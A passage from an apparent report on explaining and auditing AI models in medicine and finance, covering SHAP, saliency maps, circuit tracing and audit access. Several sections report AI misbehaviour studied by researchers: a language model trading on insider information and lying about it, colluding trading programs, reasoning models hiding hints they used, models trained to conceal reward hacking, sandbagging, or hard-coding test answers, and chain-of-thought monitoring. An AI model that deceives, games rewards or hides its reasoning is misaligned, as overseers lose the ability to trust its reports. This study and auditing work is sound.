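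Onyame and colleagues also reduced the deception without tracing its cause. They trained a small model on general examples of honesty, with nothing about insider trading, and used it to guide the training of larger ones. Among teams that had ethical instructions but faced the most severe pressure, the rate of sustained deception fell from 80% to 3%. Advocates of validation could reasonably cite this result, although it comes from one simulated scenario and a model might still deceive in another.

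### Learning systems in live markets

Some learning systems already trade with real money. Dou and colleagues note that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, and that leading hedge funds are adopting AI for trading. These facts don't show how much of the market such systems handle, or whether they resemble the simulated ones.

Central banks worry more about herding, in which many firms make the same trades at the same time. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that wider use of AI could lead firms to take similar positions and react alike in a crisis, making a fall in prices worse. The 2010 crash shows that even programs that do not learn can reinforce one another's effects, but similar models trained on similar data could make such episodes more common. A firm that examined only its own model would not know how many others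 were about to sell.

### Which failures would limits stop?

Regulators have mainly responded to runaway trading by limiting what trading programs can do. In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct market access to block orders that exceed set credit or capital limits, are duplicates, or have an implausible price or size. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. The rule does not require anyone to explain why an algorithm places an order.

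The European Union's standards for algorithmic trading, in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, also require limits on the price, value and volume of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. A firm must have a kill switch that can cancel all its outstanding orders at once. Its compliance staff must also understand, in general terms, how its algorithms work. Exchanges provide further protection when they halt trading after a sudden price movement.

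The cases above suggest that these measures work well against some failures and do nothing about others.

| Failure | Limits on the firm's orders | Kill switch | Market halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Could have stopped it in seconds | Would have cut the loss once someone used it | Might have paused the worst-affected stocks |
| Crash of 2010 | Only if they responded to the falling price | Only if the seller saw the danger | A five-second pause preceded the recovery |
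| Simulated collusion | No, because the programs place smaller orders | No, because nothing seems to be wrong | No, because prices move less |
| Insider trade by a language model | No, if the trade is an ordinary size | Only after someone discovers the trade | No |

Limits are therefore good at stopping a program that does too much. They can't detect a trade that is wrong because of why it was made, and a cap on order size doesn't stop programs that profit by trading less. For the insider trade, a firm would do better to control and record what information the model receives, and have someone look for suspicious trades made before company announcements.

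Even a simple limit depends on some understanding of the system around it. Rule 15c3-5 was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm's controls satisfied the rule, but its review did not consider what would happen if SMARS went wrong. Most of the controls checked customers' orders before they reached SMARS, so they had no effect on the flood of orders it sent out. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty and described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

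Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate prices in the live market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. To place its limits properly, it needed to know which programs could reach the market and how each might fail. That is much easier to work out than why a trained model selects one trade over another.

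Collusion is harder to guard against because it may not be visible in any one firm's program. Dou and colleagues identified its causes by forcing one program to change its orders and watching how the other responded. To run the same test on real trading systems, a supervisor would need access to competing firms' programs and somewhere to run them together before they reached the market.

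## Can explanations of a black-box model be trusted?

Researchers forced one of the simulated traders to change its orders, which showed why they colluded, and swapped marks between X-rays, which showed what the COVID-19 detectors relied on. Most post-hoc explanations take less work than these experiments. A bank runs a standard program on its lending model and gets a score for each factor, or a hospital gets a coloured map laid over the X-ray. An unfaithful explanation can look as convincing as a faithful one, so researchers have devised tests to tell them apart.

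### Sharing out a prediction

Feature attribution gives each input, or "feature", a share of the credit for one prediction. A common method, SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), uses a rule from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed as a fair way to divide winnings among players who earned them together. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority that found SHAP among the explanation methods British financial firms use most.

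Suppose a model estimates the risk of a disease from two findings, A and B. It predicts 10% for a patient with neither finding, 30% for A alone, 10% for B alone and 70% for both. A patient has both, and the doctor wants to know how much each finding contributed to the extra 60 percentage points.

The answer depends on which finding we add first. If we start with A, it raises the risk from 10% to 30%, and B then adds 40 points. If we start with B, it adds nothing, and A then adds 60 points. Shapley's rule averages over every possible order, so A gets (20 + 60)/2 = 40 points and B gets (40 + 0)/2 = 20. For n findings, the general formula is

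credit for i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other findings, |S| is the number of findings in the set, and v(S) is the model's prediction when only those findings are present. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the findings in S come before i. With two findings, it is always one half.

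The credits add up to the right total, but they hide the fact that B matters only when A is present. A second model could give the same patient the same credits and work quite differently:

| Findings present | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| A only | 30% | 50% |
| B only | 10% | 30% |
| Both | 70% | 70% |
| Credit when both are present | A 40, B 20 | A 40, B 20 |

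In the second model, each finding adds a fixed amount. If the doctor discovers that B was a laboratory error, the second model's prediction falls by 20 points, which matches B's credit, but the first model's falls by 40. A credit of zero can also mislead. A finding that adds 20 points on its own and subtracts 20 when another finding is present gets no credit, although it always changes the prediction.

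With real models, the software usually estimates the credits from a sample of combinations, because twenty findings have more than a million. Most models also can't accept a blank, so the software fills in a "missing" finding with values from other patients, and the choice of patients affects the credits. Suppose a model adds half a point of risk for every year of age. A 60-year-old's age gets a credit of +10 when compared with patients whose average age is 40, and −5 when the average is 70. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know the comparison group to interpret them.

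LIME, another widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of one patient's record, runs the model on all of them and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula approximates the model's behavior for similar patients and may be wrong for others. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list instability as one weakness of such methods, meaning that a small change in the input can produce a very different explanation.

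### True of the model, false of the patient

Even when a list of each input's contribution to a prediction accurately describes the model, people may read it as a description of the disease. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, show how much the two can differ. They simulated a hospital population in which they set every cause, trained a model on 20,000 of its patients to diagnose kidney disease, and applied SHAP to the model. The model was reasonably good, with an AUC of 0.80 on new patients.

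In the SHAP chart, the most important input was a prescription for insulin, even though insulin had no effect on the kidneys in the simulation. Diabetes caused both the kidney disease and the prescriptions, but the model had no record of diabetes. A patient who stopped taking insulin because of the chart would have been in danger and gained nothing. Smoking came last, although it caused kidney disease, because it did so by raising blood pressure, which the model already had as an input. Older age appeared to lower the risk, when the researchers had made it raise the risk, because all the simulated patients were in hospital and older people had often been admitted for other reasons.

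SHAP had worked correctly, since the model did use these patterns, and they would hold in similar hospitals. The same confusion can arise with a model simple enough to read. An odd-looking explanation is therefore weak evidence of a fault, which makes it harder to judge a model by whether its explanations make medical sense.

*Position: XAI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* goes further and argues that popular methods systematically credit inputs that are statistically unrelated to what the model predicts. For example, suppose one part of a scan shows the disease plus some glare, and another part shows only the glare. A good model subtracts the second part from the first. The glare alone is unrelated to the disease, but these methods give it a lot of credit because the model needs it. A developer looking for shortcuts might then wrongly remove it. The paper proposes that researchers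 define the question an explanation should answer before they design a method to answer it.

### A proof about feature attribution

A borrower wants to know how a slightly higher or lower income would change a model's prediction, and a tester wants to know the same about the marks on an X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large family of methods can't be relied on to answer such questions.

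The family includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference case to the actual one. Users of both methods value two of their properties. The methods are complete, meaning that the credits assigned to the inputs add up to the difference between this prediction and the average prediction for the reference cases. They are also linear, meaning here that if a model adds up separate effects, each input gets the credit it would have received on its own.

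The problem arises because the reference cases may be far from the patient. Suppose a model has one input, a blood test, and the reference value is 0. In one version of the model, the predicted risk is 20% at 0, rises steadily to 40% at 5, and keeps rising. In another, it also starts at 20% but peaks at 60% at a value of 4, then falls, passing 40% at 5. For a patient with a value of 5, completeness requires both versions to give the blood test the same credit, +20 percentage points. A doctor who concludes from this credit that a higher value would raise the predicted risk would be right only for the first version.

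Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two kinds of local behaviour a tester might want to distinguish, provided that the model is flexible enough to bend in this way, as ordinary neural networks are. They state the result in terms of two rates. Sensitivity is how reliably the tester detects the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is how reliably the tester rules it out when it is absent. For any rule based only on the credits,

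specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignored the model and raised the alarm at random 30% of the time would have a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 70%, which meets this limit exactly, so the credits can't guarantee better results than random guessing.

This is a worst-case result, so SHAP might be more reliable on real models. To test this, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, including credit applications and small photographs, and found the right answers by varying the inputs directly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case, such as LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but were no better than guessing on images.

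Bilodeau and colleagues cite a cancer-trial study that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem shows that the values could not establish this conclusion, though it may still be true.

The proof does not apply to models that are simply weighted sums, which these methods describe correctly. For other models, the slope at a given point correctly describes the effect of a small enough change in one input. Anyone who can run the model can also change the input and see what happens to the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, if there is a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would be enough to check ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark, for an effect of more than one percentage point. This check would miss fewer than a tenth of such effects and raise no false alarms.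 That many runs is practical for most classifiers, but the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so nobody could check every pixel of an X-ray in every combination.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that attribution can also fail for much simpler functions, even when only one group of inputs is correlated. It proposes crediting groups of inputs instead. For findings A and B, that would mean reporting 60 points for the pair, which is less detailed than 40 and 20 but doesn't suggest that the two act separately.

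### Heat maps

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, or heat map, like the ones that helped find the shortcuts in the COVID-19 detectors. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM works from the network's last image-processing layer and produces a coarser patch of colour. Guided Backpropagation works backwards through the network like the gradient method but discards negative values on the way, producing a crisp, easy-to-read outline.

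In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depend on what the model has learned. They first replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output end, until nothing it had learned was left. A map that explains the trained network should become unrecognisable. In a second test, they shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

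The gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation and a variant that combines it with Grad-CAM failed. In the first test, their maps barely changed when the network was entirely random. These methods mostly trace the outlines in the picture, and Adebayo and colleagues got similar images from a simple edge detector, a program that uses no trained model. A radiologist who saw a crisp outline of the lungs might take it as a sign that the model had examined them, although the outline would have appeared whether or not it had.

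Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomised several layers, the bird in one photograph was still visible in the map, but the signs had changed, scrambling which areas counted for the answer and which counted against it. A person looking at the map would probably have missed this. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later repeated the parameter test with more methods and found that methods that leave the gradients unmodified, including one version of SHAP, do respond to the randomisation.

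A map can pass these tests by depending on the model and still describe it badly. Saporta and colleagues (2022) ran a different kind of test in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, comparing seven methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on a set of chest X-rays to provide a reference. The researchers then compared the maps with that reference, and did the same with outlines by three other radiologists to show how closely people agree.

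All seven methods did significantly worse than the second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but the areas it highlighted overlapped with the reference 24% less on average than the radiologists' did. It did worst on small or irregular findings, often covering several separate spots with one large blob. The model recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUC of 0.969, yet the hottest point on the map fell on the device only about 36% of the time.

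Either the map showed incorrectly what the model used, or the model recognised the devices from something else in the film and the map correctly highlighted that instead. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations, as Saporta and colleagues acknowledge. It measures whether a map matches a radiologist's markings, and a faithful map of a model that uses a shortcut should differ from them. The results do show that a doctor shouldn't treat the coloured area as the location of the disease. Maps matched the radiologist's markings better when the model was more confident, so they are probably least accurate on the uncertain cases where a doctor would most want help.

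### Tracing steps inside a language model

Credits and heat maps connect inputs to outputs without showing what happens in between. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method that tries to show this for language models. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) call the result an attribution graph.

The researchers first train a replacement model, which resembles the original but swaps some of its hard-to-read parts for a component made of features like those in the study of MAIRA-2. They then give it one prompt and calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the next word. An error term represents whatever the replacement failed to reproduce. Finally, they remove the weak links and group similar features, which leaves a diagram of intermediate steps.

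When Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found features for Texas between the word "Dallas" and the answer "Austin", so the model seemed to work out the state first. To check, they replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". In a medical example, the prompt described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain and asked which other symptom to look for. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the prompt never named it. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested a symptom of a different illness. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, an open-source tool, now lets outsiders build graphs and run the same kind of check on models with public parameters. Neuronpedia,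 a website for this research, reports that teams from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and elsewhere have replicated and extended the work.

These checks make attribution graphs better evidence than a heat map, but the graphs are far from complete. The replacement for Anthropic's 18-layer research model predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. The researchers reported that the method gave them a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. Even a short prompt could take a person hours to work through.

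One way to measure what is missing is to calculate how much of the influence from the prompt reaches the answer without passing through an error term. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a forum post on automating part of the work, reports an average of 0.53 for two questions about capital cities. So even for very easy questions, nearly half of the influence passed at some point through a part of the calculation that the graph does not explain. A second measure, for single steps instead of whole paths, averaged 0.83. This gap is expected because omissions accumulate along a path. If each step is 83% complete and the omissions are independent, a path of three steps is about 57% complete.

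Each graph also covers only one prompt. A hospital would learn little from one patient's graph about how the model will handle the next patient, and nobody has yet shown that a collection of graphs can be used to predict where a diagnostic or trading model will fail.

### Do models report their own reasons?

Reading a model's chain of thought is much easier than tracing its features, but Anthropic's graphs gave an early reason for caution. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard method of carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from text written by people, and learned to do the arithmetic separately.

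In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They asked each multiple-choice question once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. If the model switched to the hinted option, the hint had very probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. They also corrected for switches expected by chance.

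Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. When the hint was presented as an answer obtained through unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Both models' reasoning also mentioned the hint less often on harder questions.

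A further experiment is more worrying for anyone who hopes to catch a model cheating. The researchers trained a model in six settings where a planted hint led to a wrong answer that still earned a reward. The model learned to use the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Other results from 2025 are more encouraging. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, James Chua and Owain Evans found that R1 acknowledged the influence of a professor's opinion 59% of the time, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The evaluation group METR pointed out that a hint such as "the answer is C" requires no working, so a model can easily use it without writing anything down. When METR set problems in which the hint helped only after a complicated calculation, the models nearly always showed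 in their reasoning that they were using it. A chain of thought is therefore more reliable when the model needs the text to solve the problem. The driving models described earlier fit this account, since they could plan almost the same path whatever the text contained.

Developers' own reports since then are mixed. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025) found that a monitor that could read a model's reasoning caught far more misbehaviour than one that saw only its actions and answers. In March 2026 the company reported that reasoning models are much worse at controlling their chain of thought on request than their final answers, which suggests that they would struggle to disguise it deliberately. But the hint experiments show that a model can leave out a reason without deliberately disguising it.

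Training can also make a model's written reasoning less reliable. If developers reward a model for reasoning that looks good, it may learn to write acceptable reasoning without changing what it does. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but in April 2026 it disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the scoring system in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model. Nobody outside the company could have detected this from the reasoning alone. A hospital or bank that plans to rely on a model's written reasons would need to know how the developer trained it and have new tests for each release.

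A suspicious chain of thought, such as one containing a plan to trade on secret information, is well worth investigating. But an innocent one proves little, so a compliance officer who finds no such plan can't conclude that the model had no secret information.

### Validate instead of explain

Some critics conclude that regulators should stop asking for explanations of this kind. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that present methods are unlikely to help doctors with decisions about individual patients. A heat map may show that the model used part of the lung, but it doesn't show what in that area affected the model's output. The doctor has to infer this, and will tend to assume it was whatever the doctor would have looked for. Ghassemi and her colleagues recommend thorough validation, at the hospital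 that supplied the data and elsewhere, as a more direct way to ensure safety, and they warn against making explanations a condition of clinical use.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) say that methods for explaining black-box models provide "ersatz understanding". A typical method fits a simple model to the black box's outputs and presents it as the explanation. The simple model can't match the black box everywhere, since a perfect match would make the black box unnecessary. So the explanation may not show the real reasons for an output, and people believe they understand the system when they don't.

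Babic and colleagues argue that explanations can also hamper an inquiry after a mistake. A medical system may contain several black boxes, and an investigator would have to piece together several partial explanations, none of them certain to be right. Requiring every model to be explainable would also push developers towards models that are easy to approximate, which may be less accurate at reading images or genetic data. Babic and colleagues would prefer well-designed clinical trials, at least for higher-risk devices, that measure how the system performs when its intended users operate it.

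They make an exception for decisions where fairness matters. If a model decides which patients get a scarce dialysis machine, they would use an inherently interpretable model from the start and accept some loss of accuracy, because patients are owed an open procedure. They object to explanations that are added to a model afterwards.

Much of the evidence since 2021 supports these critics. The proof about feature attribution, the radiologists' comparison and the hint experiments all show explanations that look informative but are unreliable. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of the debate over clinical decision support, adds that clinicians may read a correlation as a cause, as they easily could in the insulin example. The case for replacing explanations with validation is weaker. Babic and colleagues themselves point out that most AI devices on the American market in 2021 had reached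 it without a clinical trial. Refusing explanations would therefore not by itself have produced better evidence. Validation can also miss problems, as the asthma rule showed.

### Using explanations to choose experiments

The best reply to the critics is to accept nearly everything they say about the methods and point out that a developer can use an explanation without believing it. DeGrave and colleagues published heat maps of COVID-19 detectors, but not as proof of what the models used. The maps suggested that the left-right markers mattered, and the researchers tested this by swapping the markers. The evidence came from the swap, and it would have been equally good if the idea had come from a guess.

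An unreliable method used this way does limited harm when it raises a false alarm. Suppose a map points to 20 suspicious areas and only four of them affect the model. The team wastes 16 experiments, which for edited X-rays may take an afternoon of computing. Missing a shortcut is much worse, because nobody then runs the experiment that would have found it. A clean heat map therefore doesn't justify skipping a test. Developers also need other ways to find possible shortcuts, such as asking doctors who know how the hospital takes its X-rays, comparing error rates between groups of patients, and checking for shortcuts found in earlier models.

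Experiments that change a model's inputs can also mislead. An edited film may contain traces of the editing, and the model may respond to those, so a careful tester includes a control edit that should make no difference. Changing one input at a time would miss much of how a model like the one with findings A and B works, because removing B has no effect on a patient without A. These experiments also show what affects the model's prediction, not what causes the disease. Deleting the insulin prescription from a patient's record lowers the predicted risk but does not make the patient's kidneys healthier.

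This reply leaves less disagreement between the two papers than their titles suggest. Babic and colleagues accept that researchers may use several approximations of a black box to produce testable hypotheses and improve a system. They object to regulators requiring an explanation before a device can be sold. A developer can meet that requirement with a SHAP chart, which takes little effort to make and may be no more informative than guessing. Regulators could instead require a list of suspected shortcuts, with the experiment run on each, the result predicted beforehand and the actual result. This would be harder to produce but much more useful, because an auditor could repeat the experiments without trusting the explanations that suggested them.

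## Do explanations help people find a model's errors?

A list of suspected shortcuts leaves out any that its writer didn't think of, so researchers have tested whether explanations help people find faults they haven't been told about. Auditors and developers look for such faults before release, often over weeks, and can run the model as many times as they like. Users, such as doctors, judge one output at a time, after someone else has approved the model for use. An explanation may help one group but not the other.

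### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in models and checked whether explanations exposed them. They trained one model to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, and pasted a hospital's tag onto every training X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. In other models, the shortcut was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the shortcut to new images switched its answer, more than 85% of the time, to the category paired with that shortcut in training. In a sound model, this happened less than 10% of the time.

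Heat maps did pick out the tag when the researchers chose X-rays that had it. They scored each heat map by how closely it matched a map that marks only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. The faulty bone-age model's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method. But the sound model's maps scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on the same X-rays, although that model wasn't using the tag, so an inspector could easily have rejected it by mistake.

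A map can't highlight the tag on films that don't have it. The two models' maps of these films differed, quite strongly for three of the four methods, but someone inspecting a faulty model rarely has a sound copy to compare it with. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

The team also tried concept activation (TCAV), which measures how much a model's answer depends on an idea the tester defines with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the tester supplied examples of them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When the tester supplied only medical concepts, the results for the faulty and sound models were statistically indistinguishable.

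Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before. The researchers warned one of two groups about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
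|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had no warning, those who saw an explanation were less keen on the faulty model than those who saw none, but they didn't reject it. Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV rated it below the middle of the scale. Professional auditors might do better than this group, and results from dog images may not apply to X-rays. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanation methods when the shortcut is unknown and concludes, more hopefully, that some may be able to detect one. A good score for a method still wouldn't show that a person using it would notice the fault.

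### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditors of language models have to search more widely, because the fault may be a tendency that appears only in certain conversations. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how trainers score a model instead of doing what they want. Four teams searched for the objective without knowing what it was, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

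The Anthropic study also introduced a technique for such searches. The investigator makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. That message may reveal something the model has learned to conceal when it answers as an assistant.

People can find a fault that a model has been trained to hide, but four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and the same people can't repeat the search once they know the answer. Another exercise that year, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, went worse for the auditors. Those who could only send queries and read the replies couldn't identify the models that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities.

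### What each level of access allows

An auditor's chances depend partly on what the developer hands over. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor receives | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | The output for any input the auditor chooses | Run test sets, edit inputs, try to provoke failures |
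| Partial ("grey-box") | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Use that information to guide the search for failures |
| Full ("white-box") | The parameters and internal activity, with freedom to retrain the model | Calculate which inputs will cause failures, study internal steps, bring out hidden abilities by retraining |
| Records ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, design documents and the developer's own test results | Trace a fault to the data or a design decision, and run tests the developer left out |

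With full access to an image classifier, for example, an auditor can calculate how to alter each pixel to push the model towards a mistake. An auditor who can only send queries has to estimate this from many trials. Full access may also provide evidence that a fault is absent, which a finite number of queries can't do without further assumptions. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. If no decoder could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user was liberal or conservative, the model would be unlikely to treat the two differently. This is a stronger use of decoders than in the driving studies, where finding the obstacle in the model's internal activity didn't show that the model used that information. Even so, a poor decoder may miss information that is present.

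Records can be just as useful as explanations and need no new science. Anyone with the pneumonia detector's training data could have seen how much more common the disease was at one hospital than at the other, and a reader of Uber's design documents could have found the rule that discarded a pedestrian's history.

Developers worry that auditors will leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their own programs on the developer's servers without being able to copy the parameters, or work at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors to nuclear plants, and financial auditors work under confidentiality rules backed by law.

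Not everyone agrees that auditors need so much access. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position, that an informative audit requires at least the ability to query the system, and that queries also have advantages. They work on any kind of model, carry less risk of a leak, and show what the system actually does, so the auditor doesn't have to worry about whether an explanation is faithful.

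### Does more access find more faults?

Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on a larger scale, using a language model instead of human auditors. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They trained half the versions on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour, then trained all of them further to stop them disclosing it.

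The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. They ran each combination of target and tool 16 times.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
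| Writing the user's messages, with a second model's help | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the target's answer, with a second model's help | 51.6% |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Altering the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools sent text to the model and read its replies, although an ordinary chat service may not let customers send text in these forms. Tools that read or changed the model's internals helped with some models. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, these tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone. No tool raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had the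 stronger training.

Some individual cases were more encouraging. One model criticised proposed laws on AI but otherwise behaved normally. With chat alone, the investigator identified this behaviour in one of 16 runs. When it could see the model's internal features, some of which related to regulation and criticism of government, it asked about those subjects and succeeded in eight runs. Two of the query tools each raised this to 15.

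A tool could also reveal a clue that the investigator didn't use. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. Its features for the format of competition problems were active, which was a good lead, but the investigator still asked general questions about puzzles and code. Summaries of automated conversations also distracted the investigator by leading it to look for faults, such as a drive for self-preservation, that it would rarely have considered from chat alone.

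These results don't show how well human auditors would do. A more capable investigator might make better use of the internal tools, and faults that researchers plant by brief extra training may be easier to find than those that develop during ordinary training. But the results are a reason not to assume that an auditor with full access will automatically find more faults. The auditor also has to know what to look for and how to test it.

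### Doctors and a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explaining a diagnostic model's output protects clinicians from being misled by a bad model. The researchers showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a history, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

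Each clinician first saw two cases without AI. They then saw six more, three with estimates from a reasonably accurate model and three with estimates from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw the models' heat maps.

| What the clinician saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| The case alone | 73.0% |
| Accurate model | 75.9% |
| Accurate model with heat map | 77.4% |
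| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by far more than the accurate model raised it. Heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 percentage points lost, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a useful benefit remains possible, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without any AI.

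Many heat maps are misleading, but these showed clues to the models' bias. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the model's map highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well outside the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. Training might help, since two-thirds of the participants hadn't known that AI could be systematically biased, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. But a hospital can't count on its doctors to catch a faulty model just by showing them a map.

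Heat maps may add little even when the model is good. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, AI predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map brought it to 88.5%, which wasn't a significant improvement. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such experiments, rates this study among the least prone to bias.

### Citations that support a wrong answer

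A language model can give its reasons in words and cite sources for them, which ought to be easier to check than a coloured patch. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of this with 46 physicians in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 questions alone and then saw answers from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The physicians judged whether the sources supported each of CORA's answers, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct, and could then change their own.

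Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The citations were also a useful guide to CORA's accuracy. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when most of the physicians who rated the citations found at least one that supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the other questions.

When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. Although these groups are small, the gap is too wide to be due to chance. However, the researchers didn't assign the supporting citations at random, and questions on which a source seems to back the wrong answer may be harder.

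### An experiment in which explanations helped

The best recent evidence for explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave everyone the same 20 cases. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw output from GPT-4. Of those three, one saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, one saw a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and one saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

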